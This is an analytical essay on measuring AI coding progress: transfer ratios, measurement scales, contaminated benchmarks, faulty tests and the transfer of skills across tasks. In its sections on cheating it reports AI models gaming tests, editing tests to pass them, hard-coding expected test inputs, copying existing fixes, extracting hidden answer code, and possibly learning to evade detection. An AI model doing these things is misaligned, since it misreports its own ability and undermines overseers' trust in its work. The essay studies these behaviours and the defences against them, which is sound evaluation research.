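Optimising a bad measure can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that which of these happens depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. If every grader in a training set misses a few minor faults, further training will at worst stop helping. But if a few graders give full marks to an empty program, strong optimisation will train the model to exploit them, and it may get worse at the real task.

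### The transfer ratio

Researchers cannot observe the two parts of a gain separately, but they can test the model on tasks unlike those it trained on. The *transfer ratio* is the gain on those tasks divided by the gain on tasks like the training ones, with both gains measured on the same stated scale.

Suppose training raises a model's score by 20 percentage points on new tasks of the type it trained on, by 12 points on new coding tasks of other types, and by 4 points on open-ended tasks that people judge. The transfer ratio is 12/20 = 0.6 for other coding tasks and 4/20 = 0.2 for open-ended tasks. If all three sets respond equally to broad ability (the same $\lambda$), then eight of the 20 points come from skill at the trained type of task, eight from coding skill that doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks, and four from ability that carries over to all three sets.

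That condition is doubtful, because the ratio depends on the scale. Suppose the three scores rose from 40% to 60%, from 20% to 32% and from 2% to 6%. Besides percentage points, the gains can be measured in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the success rate, or by the time horizon. Lewis estimates that on METR's tasks every 6 points of score correspond to about one doubling of the horizon. The table assumes that the same holds for all three sets and that each horizon starts at one hour.

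| Scale | Gain, trained type | Gain, other coding | Gain, open-ended | Ratio, other coding | Ratio, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 12 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Log-odds | 0.81 | 0.63 | 1.14 | 0.78 | 1.41 |
| Doublings of time horizon | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Hours of time horizon | 9.1 | 3.0 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

The same results could support a claim that almost nothing carried over to open-ended work, or that open-ended work improved more than the trained tasks did. Both readings are arithmetically correct, and they differ over whether going from 2% to 6% success on open-ended tasks is a small step or a big one. The log-odds figure is so high because the success rate tripled from a very low base.

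### Why no scale has equal steps

Lewis argued in an August 2026 essay that AI capability has no proper unit. If so, nobody can settle whether a score and the ability behind it grow at the same rate. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer. For a capability measure to work this way, equal steps in the measure would have to match equal steps in whatever it measures, and that thing would have to be practically identical to the ability people care about. A measure with a looser connection to that ability can only be used to rank models.

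Lewis takes the time horizon as an example. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719. If each minute were an equal step in ability, that single update would be a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks part of the explanation is that the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady progress in ability would look like exponential growth in the horizon. Counting doublings instead of minutes avoids the absurd conclusion, but there is no independent evidence that each doubling is an equal step in ability.

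Statistical indices have this problem too. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 50 benchmarks into one number by assuming an S-shaped curve between ability and score. The shape of that curve determines how much a given gain in benchmark scores raises the index. Lewis notes that a straight line with its ends cut off fits the same data just as well, though he thinks the choice of curve affects the details more than the broad trend. The harder problem is that skill at answering benchmark questions may not be proportional to the ability the questions are supposed to test.

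Commenters on the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* mostly accept its argument but doubt that it is fatal. One wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees. Another pointed out that temperature was not simple either. Thermometers based on different physical effects can agree at two fixed points and disagree in between, but engineers still got useful predictions by checking their models against outcomes they cared about. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier post with a similar thesis, is less critical of time horizons because they estimate a real quantity. A commenter on that post asked for an example of a trend that was straight on a warped scale and then stopped being straight.

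That last reply is partly right for forecasters, who can extend a line without knowing whether its steps are equal. Lewis accepts this, but the forecaster still has to specify what level of the measure would count as automated research, for example, and a straight line doesn't help with that.

The choice of scale affects the transfer ratio more than it affects a single gain, because the ratio divides one gain by another. A ratio of 0.2 is therefore hard to interpret without the starting scores. Some comparisons still hold on any scale. If a model gets no better at open-ended tasks, the ratio is zero. If two training runs start from the same model and reach the same score on trained-type tasks, the one that ends higher on open-ended tasks has transferred more.

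### Inflation that stays constant, grows or jumps

A forecast depends less on the size of the target-specific part than on how it changes over time. The table gives invented time horizons, in hours, for five models, one per year. In the first row, broad ability alone doubles the horizon each year. The other rows include inflation, the factor by which target-specific skill multiplies the horizon.

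| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inflation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Constant inflation (always ×2) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Growing inflation (the factor doubles every two years) | 1 | 2.8 | 8 | 23 | 64 |
| One-off jump (×4 from year 2) | 1 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

Constant inflation doesn't change the slope, so the forecaster gets the doubling time right but expects each milestone exactly one year too early. Growing inflation makes the slope too steep. The horizon appears to double every eight months instead of every twelve, and the error grows the further ahead the forecast goes. A one-off jump in inflation could occur when companies adopt a new kind of training. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line fitted through all five years would then show 1.6 doublings a year, but a line through the last three years would show the correct rate of one.

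The score reaches 64 hours in year 4 with either growing inflation or the jump, so the latest score isn't enough to tell them apart. By year 6, it would be 512 hours with growing inflation and 256 hours with the jump, compared with 64 hours from broad ability alone.

One way to test whether score inflation is growing is to compare models from different years that have the same coding score, such as an old flagship and a new small model, on a second set of tasks unlike anything companies train on. If inflation is constant, the models should do equally well on the second set. If it is growing, newer models should do progressively worse. If it jumped once, models from before the jump should beat those from after it, with no further decline among the later ones. This test needs only rankings, so it is safer than tracking the gap between the two scores, which can widen in percentage points while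 staying level in log-odds. However, small models may differ from old flagships in other ways.

The Epoch index and METR's time horizons both began rising faster in 2024, around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The cause is hard to diagnose. Ability may have begun growing faster, or inflation may have begun to grow with the new training. Lewis suggests that the measuring instrument may have changed instead. Benchmarks released from 2024 on distinguish between models of similar ability about one and a half times as sharply as earlier ones, so the same improvement raises scores more. METR's trend also steepens at about the point where models finish the very short tasks, roughly the easiest quarter of the set, and move on to longer ones. In the two-part model, a change in the instrument would be an increase in $\lambda$,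 with no change in the growth of $A$ or $T$.

Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Comparing models with equal scores would help detect growing inflation, but it could not distinguish a real acceleration from a rise in $\lambda$, because in both cases old and new models with the same score would have the same ability. To tell those two apart, researchers need a test whose sharpness stays constant. The closest example Lewis mentions is WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply than most. It showed no acceleration in 2024.

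## Scores gained through leaked answers, faulty tests and cheating

A model's coding score can rise without the model getting better at programming. The model may have seen the answers during training, the tests may accept wrong work, or the model may get past the grader without doing the task. In the two-part model, all three add to $T$, the target-specific part of the score. They are easier to investigate than narrow skill because an auditor can read the tests, compare a patch with the original fix and check the log of the model's actions.

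### Leaked answers

SWE-bench's tasks come from public repositories, so the answers are public too. A company that collects code from GitHub for training will probably collect many of the human-written fixes with it. OpenAI released a hand-checked subset, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites leaked answers and faulty tests as the reasons.

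OpenAI first noticed the leaks in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests used a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that this parameter might have been introduced in version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, the web framework involved. Nobody could work that out from the issue, so the model had evidently learned about later versions of the code.

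OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the issue, the human fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to get the model being tested to reproduce what it had memorized. A separate judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Every model reproduced the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini reproduced one fix including the line numbers.

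The audit shows that answers leaked but not how much the leaks raised scores, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 near-impossible tasks from memory, its score was roughly six points too high, since those tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. The best score on the benchmark had also risen by six points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory may have helped with ordinary tasks as well, where a remembered solution looks the same as one the model worked out.

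Leaks also build up over time. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes a cycle in which the field adopts a fixed benchmark, scores climb towards the ceiling and a newer benchmark takes over. The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, already showed signs of memorisation by April 2026, when OpenAI noted them alongside its GPT-5.5 scores. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 carried a similar footnote. OpenAI's probing had earlier found leaks in SWE-Bench Pro to be much rarer and milder than in the benchmark it replaced, and no model could recite a complete fix.

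A forecaster who follows one ageing benchmark may therefore see score inflation that grows over time, which makes the trend too steep. Switching to a new benchmark removes most of this inflation for a while. METR's time horizons should be less affected, since most of the tasks are private.

### Tests that reject correct work

Faulty tests can raise or lower a score. OpenAI's February audit mostly found tests that were too strict, which lower it. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 Verified tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

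In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In one task, models had to make a tool that draws diagrams of code read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description left out. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The tests covered all three, but the description given to models covered only one. A further 5.1% of tasks had assorted other faults.

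OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, where faults are more common, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

*SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best score had reached 97% by September 2026. No model could score above about 84% if the 82 tasks were impossible to pass. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Some models may have become good at guessing what a project's developers would call a new function, but it is at least as likely that they memorized the original fix. In that case, the latest gains in score are mostly due to contamination.

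SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, and OpenAI recommended it in February as the replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the benchmark in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

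One of the broken tasks concerned the format of a table of contents. The instructions showed one space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

Not all the broken tasks are too strict. In some, the main fault was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group and the engineers 9.4%. Subtracting these leaves 23% to 25% of tasks whose tests or instructions work against a correct solution. Suppose the true figure is a quarter. If a model passes a share $s$ of the sound tasks and a share $f$ of the faulty ones, a score of 80.3% means that

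$$0.75\,s + 0.25\,f = 0.803$$

| Share of faulty tasks passed ($f$) | Share of sound tasks passed ($s$) |
|---|---|
| 21% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 74% |

A model that failed every faulty task could score no more than 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a fifth of them. A model can pass some faulty tasks because a strict test, though it rejects many correct solutions, accepts any that happen to match the original. In the table-of-contents task, a model could pass by finding the two-space format elsewhere in the code, guessing it or remembering it. The best model's success rate on sound tasks could be anywhere from 74% to 100%, so its overall score may overstate or understate that rate.

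Faulty tests cast less doubt on the eight-month rise in scores than on the scores themselves. The tests were present at both the start and the end of the period, so they could have contributed to the rise only if models got better at passing them. Even in the most extreme case, where the early model failed every faulty task and the later one passed them all, the success rate on sound tasks would have more than doubled, from 31% to 74%. This calculation assumes that models earned their passes on the sound tasks, but some models looked up the answers.

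### Tests that accept wrong work

Weak tests are harder to notice than strict ones because people rarely investigate a success. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for weak tests by having Claude Sonnet 4 write patches that were wrong but might pass. At least one wrong patch passed all the tests on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on 4 of 16 usable tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection made for training. Rajan made only one attempt at each R2E-Gym task, so the true share is probably higher for that collection.

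A task that accepts wrong patches might not affect scores if models usually submit correct ones, so Rajan compared the success rates of 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions on the 14 tasks with weak tests and the 35 others. Among tasks that human developers had rated equally difficult, the success rate was 14 percentage points higher on those with weak tests. If the weak tests caused the whole difference, they would have raised the average score on these 49 tasks by about four points.

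That figure is less certain than Rajan's narrow confidence interval of 12 to 16 points suggests. All 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, which came from only two projects, so adding more submissions does little to rule out the possibility that those 14 tasks are easier for AI in some way the human ratings did not capture.

METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without telling them which patches came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, a model's score fell by 24 percentage points when maintainers'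 decisions replaced the automated grade.

The effect on time horizons was larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. If that ratio stayed constant, a forecaster relying on the tests would expect every milestone 2.6 doublings too early, or about a year and a half at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found.

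It is unclear whether the ratio stays constant. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the bug or broke other code, but others only for poor style. The models had one attempt, whereas a person would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. Style also matters less in research, where much experimental code is used for only a week. For forecasts about research, the patches that did not work therefore matter more than those rejected for style, because a faulty experiment can produce a wrong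 finding.

### How often models cheat

Besides altering the grader or recognising the test inputs, a model can hack the reward by copying a fix that somebody has already made.

Cheating is hard to count because an odd solution may still be honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solved this by using tasks that no honest solution could pass. It changed the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, a changed test may require it to report that 7 is not prime. The models could see and edit the tests, but were told to follow the written task and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass was cheating.

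GPT-5 cheated to pass 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short programming-contest problems with one wrong value, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Claude models usually cheated by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, possibly because models cheated after honest attempts failed.

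ImpossibleBench measures what a model does when cheating is possible and is the only way to pass. These rates don't mean that three-quarters of GPT-5's ordinary SWE-bench score came from cheating, because the real benchmark hides its tests and a model that can solve a task has less reason to cheat.

Copying an existing fix is a bigger threat to the real benchmarks. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own models, audited the records of runs on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that in 63% of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had found an existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor removed the repository's history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to *The Double-Edged Sword of Code RL*, a commentary on these results. Cursor competes with Anthropic, but the score of its own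 Composer 2.5 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The score of the older Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed.

If these are SWE-Bench Pro scores, about 55 points of Opus 4.8 Max's score came from copied fixes, but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer copy them. It could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without copying. A count of cheating runs can therefore greatly exaggerate how much cheating raised a score. Still, 14 points is a large error, and the error is growing if newer models lose much more than older ones.

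Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models would look for answers to new tasks when there were none to find. Nine models worked on 20 bugs and small changes from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, without access to the internet or later versions of the code. Nearly every model searched for the answer on some tasks, mostly the hardest ones. Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the study did not examine their training.

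Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, making essentially no such attempts, which is hard to reconcile with Cursor's 63%. The two tests used different tasks and instructions, and the models in Gui's test could only read the code and propose a plan. Either difference might explain the conflict. Cheating rates seem to depend so much on the set-up that the rate on one benchmark is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

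### Good results on visible examples, poor results on hidden ones

A model can also do well on the cases it can see and badly on the rest without setting out to cheat. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked five models to build small AI agents for jobs such as translating scientific papers or answering questions about a database. The model received a written description and two example cases. Six hidden cases then tested the finished agent, including on requirements stated in the description but missing from the examples.

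The models made 50 agents from scratch. Eleven scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples when development ended but averaged only 9.9 on the hidden cases. Only one of the eleven had the answers to its examples written into its code. Of 270 runs on hidden cases that Wang and colleagues traced, 58% produced no valid result, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time. When one builder repeated all ten tasks with two and a half times as long for each case, a gap remained, and the agents averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases.

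Another part of the study, in which the models had to improve a working agent, gives a fairer comparison because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The models raised the agent's score by 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones, so only about one-seventh of the gain carried over to the hidden cases. In 14 of 25 runs, they had fitted the agent to the visible cases. One of DeepSeek's models sorted tasks by keyword and gave each kind its own prepared instructions, which raised the score by 59.4 points on the visible cases and lowered it by 15.1 on the hidden ones. Part of the gain that didn't carry over was luck, because the study kept whichever version did best on the visible cases, which is the regressional form of the Goodhart effect.

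In *AgentSWE*, models tuned an agent to a handful of examples, whereas a reinforcement learning run tunes a model to thousands of tasks. Special rules can satisfy ten tasks much more easily than a thousand varied ones, so the one-seventh figure should not be applied to reinforcement learning.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found that visible tests become less informative as programs get longer. They asked coding agents to write 30 programs, from a simple file reader to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature alone, and the hidden ones checked several features together. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables or grouping rows, while a hidden test would check both in one query.

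All the agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the program. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some long programs had small gaps. In the most blatant case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a working compiler.

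"Reward hacking" is too broad a label for the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores, though Zhao and colleagues use it that way. A programmer who builds each feature honestly but designs the overall program badly would also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Forecasts should account for the gap because tasks in coding benchmarks are getting longer, which could widen it. However, stronger models had smaller gaps, so the two trends may partly cancel out.

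### What cheating does to time horizons

METR checks its evaluations for cheating, partly with automated monitors that it had recently improved, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). It normally counts a cheating run as a failure. This choice made little difference to forecasts for most of the history of the time-horizon trend, but it made a very large difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

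| How METR treats the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (standard practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the choice of how to count cheating changes the figure by the equivalent of more than two and a half years of progress.

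None of the three rules measures skill properly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and Cursor's results suggest that this is often wrong. Leaving the runs out sounds like a fair compromise, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a high horizon, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.)

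The more cheating METR detects, the more conservative its rule makes the trend, but undetected cheating has the opposite effect. METR warns that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may have become better behaved or may have learned to avoid detection.

### What the defences achieve

Hiding the tests is the simplest defence. In *ImpossibleBench*, it reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models did worse on the original, solvable tasks because they could no longer check their work against the tests. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but less well against models that wrote special cases for the test inputs.

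Zhong and colleagues also found that the strictest instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on contest problems with contradictory tests. On the more realistic SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions reduced it only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model stop and report that the task needed a human was more effective there, reducing the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

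Companies can hide tests during training as well. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train What You Deploy*, trained coding agents with hidden verifiers. They also describe a method that copies an agent's changes into a clean workspace before grading, so that tampering with the original workspace would bring no reward. They did not measure how much cheating either method prevented.

Hidden tests give no protection if the model can look up the answer. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes replacing the repository's history with a single starting version and blocking access to GitHub to prevent this, but warns that these fixes may be incomplete. Cursor's results show how much such measures can affect scores. NIST, the US standards agency, reports a similar case in which models searched the internet for benchmark answers. Their performance fell by about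 15% when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of the answers. As Gui found, models may keep looking for answers after they have been removed, even though this no longer raises their scores.

Mehta and colleagues' run used a regression gate, which gives a patch no reward if it breaks an existing test. Such gates can miss breakage, as METR's maintainers found when patches that passed every existing test still broke other code.

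The remaining defence is to audit and repair the tasks, which AI has made cheaper but not yet reliable. Rajan had a language model write extra tests for 11 weak tasks to catch incorrect patches. Another language model judged that the new tests had repaired 10 of the 11. But when Rajan ran a sample of eight approved tests, only one worked as intended, and six failed even on the correct fix. Rajan then ran every new test on the correct fix and discarded the 62% that failed. With repeated attempts, this repaired 9 of the 11 tasks for $3.60.

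The repair procedure only requires a new test to accept the original human fix, so the test could still reject other correct solutions and turn a task that was too lenient into one that is too strict. Rajan also did not train a model on the repaired tasks, so the study cannot show whether better tests lead to models that program better.

Ganhotra proposes that every published benchmark score should come with a record of how people checked the tasks and guarded against leaks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI published the overall results of its audits but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone who has the old results could recalculate every model's score on the sound tasks alone and see how much of the trend remains.

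## Whether training on some coding tasks improves other coding work

A model that passes sound tests without cheating has some real skill, but that skill may be limited to one kind of task. Researchers can test this by training a model on one kind of coding task and evaluating it on others. Their results seem to conflict. In one study, models that had become far better at fixing GitHub issues were mostly no better at closely related programming tasks. In another, a single training run raised scores on every outside benchmark the researchers tested.

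### Better at SWE-bench, no better at nearby tasks

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues tested seven public models that other groups had trained to fix GitHub issues (*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, 2026). This training had raised the models' SWE-bench Verified scores by 13 to 33 percentage points. Django supplies 46% of that benchmark, so Shibaev and colleagues built three new kinds of task from Django's code. If the training had improved the models' general coding ability, they should have improved on these tasks too.

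In the first kind of task, the model writes a missing function from a description. In the second, it completes a half-written function. In the third, it gets an error report and a file with one broken function, which it has to repair. Django's own tests graded the answers for 359 functions. The models also attempted recent problems from LiveCodeBench.

| Test | Median change, in points | Models that improved |
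|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +27.4 | 7 of 7 |
| Writing a missing function | +2.5 | 6 of 7 |
| Completing a function | −5.0 | 1 of 7 |
| Repairing a function | −6.7 | 1 of 7 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.9 | 2 of 7 |

Scores fell in 18 of the 28 outside comparisons. Each model had only one attempt at each task, so a change of a few points may be due to chance. But six of the seven models got worse at repair, which looks like the most similar of the four kinds of task to fixing an issue.

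Shibaev and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on each kind of Django task in turn. All six resulting models improved by 5 to 23 points on the task they were trained on, but 13 of 18 scores on the other tests fell.

Some of these failures had little to do with programming. On the Django tasks, about 47% of the answers that went from right to wrong had formatting or indentation errors, and the other 53% had real coding mistakes. One small model's score on the missing-function tasks dropped from 53% to 6%, largely because it wrapped its code in tags it had learned to use as an agent.

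The form of the test mattered even more. The seven models had learned to work as agents, searching files and running commands over many steps, but the Django tests required a single answer without tools. In a small additional experiment, Shibaev and colleagues tested one model, before and after training, on the missing-function task in both forms.

| | Single answer | Agent, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
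| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the starting model | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| After training on GitHub issues | 66.6% | 39.6% |

The starting model could usually write the function, but it rarely did so when it had to use an agent's tools and finish in ten steps. Training hardly changed the single-answer score but greatly raised the agent score. The model had gained 33.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, so the transfer ratio in percentage points is about 0.08 for single answers and 0.93 for agent work on the same functions. Part of the agent gain may come from finishing in fewer steps, because the trained model reached 63.5% when it had 75 steps. Shibaev and colleagues did not test the starting model with 75 steps.

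So the training seems to have taught the model much more about operating as an agent than about writing code. That skill is useful well beyond SWE-bench, but a model that already handles its tools well has much less to gain. This part of the improvement therefore looks more like a one-time jump than a trend.

### A skill that faded with distance

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, studied mathematics and question answering. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a small Qwen model on a benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems. Training on the test problems gave almost no advantage. On the MATH competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 68.8% to 74.0% either way.

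Chen and colleagues conclude that the training and test problems are so alike that we can learn little from a high test score about how far the skill extends. The result is also evidence against memorisation, since a model that memorised answers should have done better after practising on the test questions themselves.

To measure how far the skill extended, they trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five sets of 80, each less similar to the training problems than the last. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the most similar set, 5.0 on the middle one and 1.25 on the fourth, and lost 2.5 on the least similar. Dividing each change by the gain on the most similar set gives a transfer ratio of 0.69 for the middle set, 0.17 for the fourth and a negative value for the last. The 2.5-point loss is only two problems in 80, so it is weak evidence that training did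 harm. The steady decline in gains is more convincing because a smaller model's gains shrank in the same order.

Chen and colleagues also rewrote problems so that a familiar rule no longer held, for example by changing the order of arithmetic operations. The larger trained model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones. It often got the rewritten problems wrong because it still applied the usual rule. They give no score for the untrained model on the rewritten problems, so this weakness may be unrelated to reinforcement learning. They caution that their findings may not hold for code.

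### Gains on six outside benchmarks

The run by Mehta and colleagues on 1,700 coding tasks had a much broader effect. The table shows their results, with the gain in log-odds added. The last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if training had no effect.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain, points | Gain, log-odds | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 | 0.20 | 0.059 |
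| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 | 0.53 | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 | 0.79 | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 | 2.3 | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0% | 7.6% | 7.6 | infinite | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 | 1.85 | 0.089 |

DeepSWE tasks involve adding new features to existing software, and the Terminal-Bench versions contain command-line jobs in areas such as system administration, security and data science. SWE-Marathon tasks involve building complete systems. Experts estimate that some of these would take a person up to 400 hours, which is longer than any task in the training set.

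The choice between percentage points and log-odds changes which gains look large. The gain on SWE-Marathon was about four times the gain on SWE-Bench Pro in percentage points, but nine times in log-odds. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was larger than the gain on Terminal-Bench 3 in percentage points, but only a third as large in log-odds. Log-odds are also sensitive to small differences in scores near zero. If the untrained model had solved two SWE-Marathon tasks instead of one, the gain would have been a quarter smaller in percentage points (15 instead of 20), but about 40% smaller in log-odds (1.10 instead of 1.85).

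SWE-Bench Pro ranks last on both scales, although it has the same format as most of the training tasks. Limited room for improvement is a likelier explanation than the skill carrying over better to unfamiliar work. A model that fails all of the benchmark's faulty tasks can score at most about 75%, and training closed about a third of the gap to that ceiling. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it closed 45% of the gap to a perfect score. Mehta and colleagues report no score on unused tasks from their own collection, so there is no proper baseline for a transfer ratio.

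They did take several precautions. They collected the training tasks before four of the six benchmarks came out, and found no overlap with any of them. They decided in advance to use the final version of the model, and didn't tune any settings on the benchmarks. For Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon, they used a different *harness* (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) than in training.

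The samples are small, though. The SWE-Marathon gain is a rise from one task to five out of 20, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 42. Three of the six gains in the table narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so those two results are not independent. But when Mehta and colleagues pooled the five independent sets of tasks, they got a p-value below 0.001. For the three sets released after they had collected the training tasks, the p-value was 0.004. The overall improvement is therefore unlikely to be luck.

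Two of the starting scores come from other organisations' tests. When Mehta and colleagues ran the untrained model on DeepSWE themselves, it scored 26.5% instead of the published 31.0%. They did not run it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a difference of that size would equal about a third of the gain. They also do not describe any check for copied fixes, which had inflated other models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro. Since their employer sells such tasks, an independent replication would be especially valuable.

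### What the trained model did differently

Mehta and colleagues compared the two models' attempts at tasks that only the trained model solved. The untrained model's failures fell into four types:

- It built most of a feature but dropped a stated requirement.
- It tested only the cases its code already handled. One specification covered named and anonymous functions, but the model supported only anonymous ones and tested only those.
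- It broke something that had to stay intact. Asked to stop web pages from shifting as they loaded, it deleted two components.
- It checked its work against a mistaken assumption. It treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional, then validated the solution on data that relied on the same mistake.

The trained model avoided these failures on the same tasks. Mehta and colleagues did not count how often each type occurred before and after training, so their examples make it plausible, but do not show, that all four became rarer.

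Most of the untrained model's failures on DeepSWE were near misses, and the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. Under pass/fail grading, a little more thoroughness can then raise the score a lot, so the benchmark gain, though real, could come from quite a modest underlying change. If every task had 20 requirements and the model met each one independently with the same probability, it would only have to raise that probability from 94.3% to 95.9% to go from solving 31.0% of tasks to solving 43.4%.

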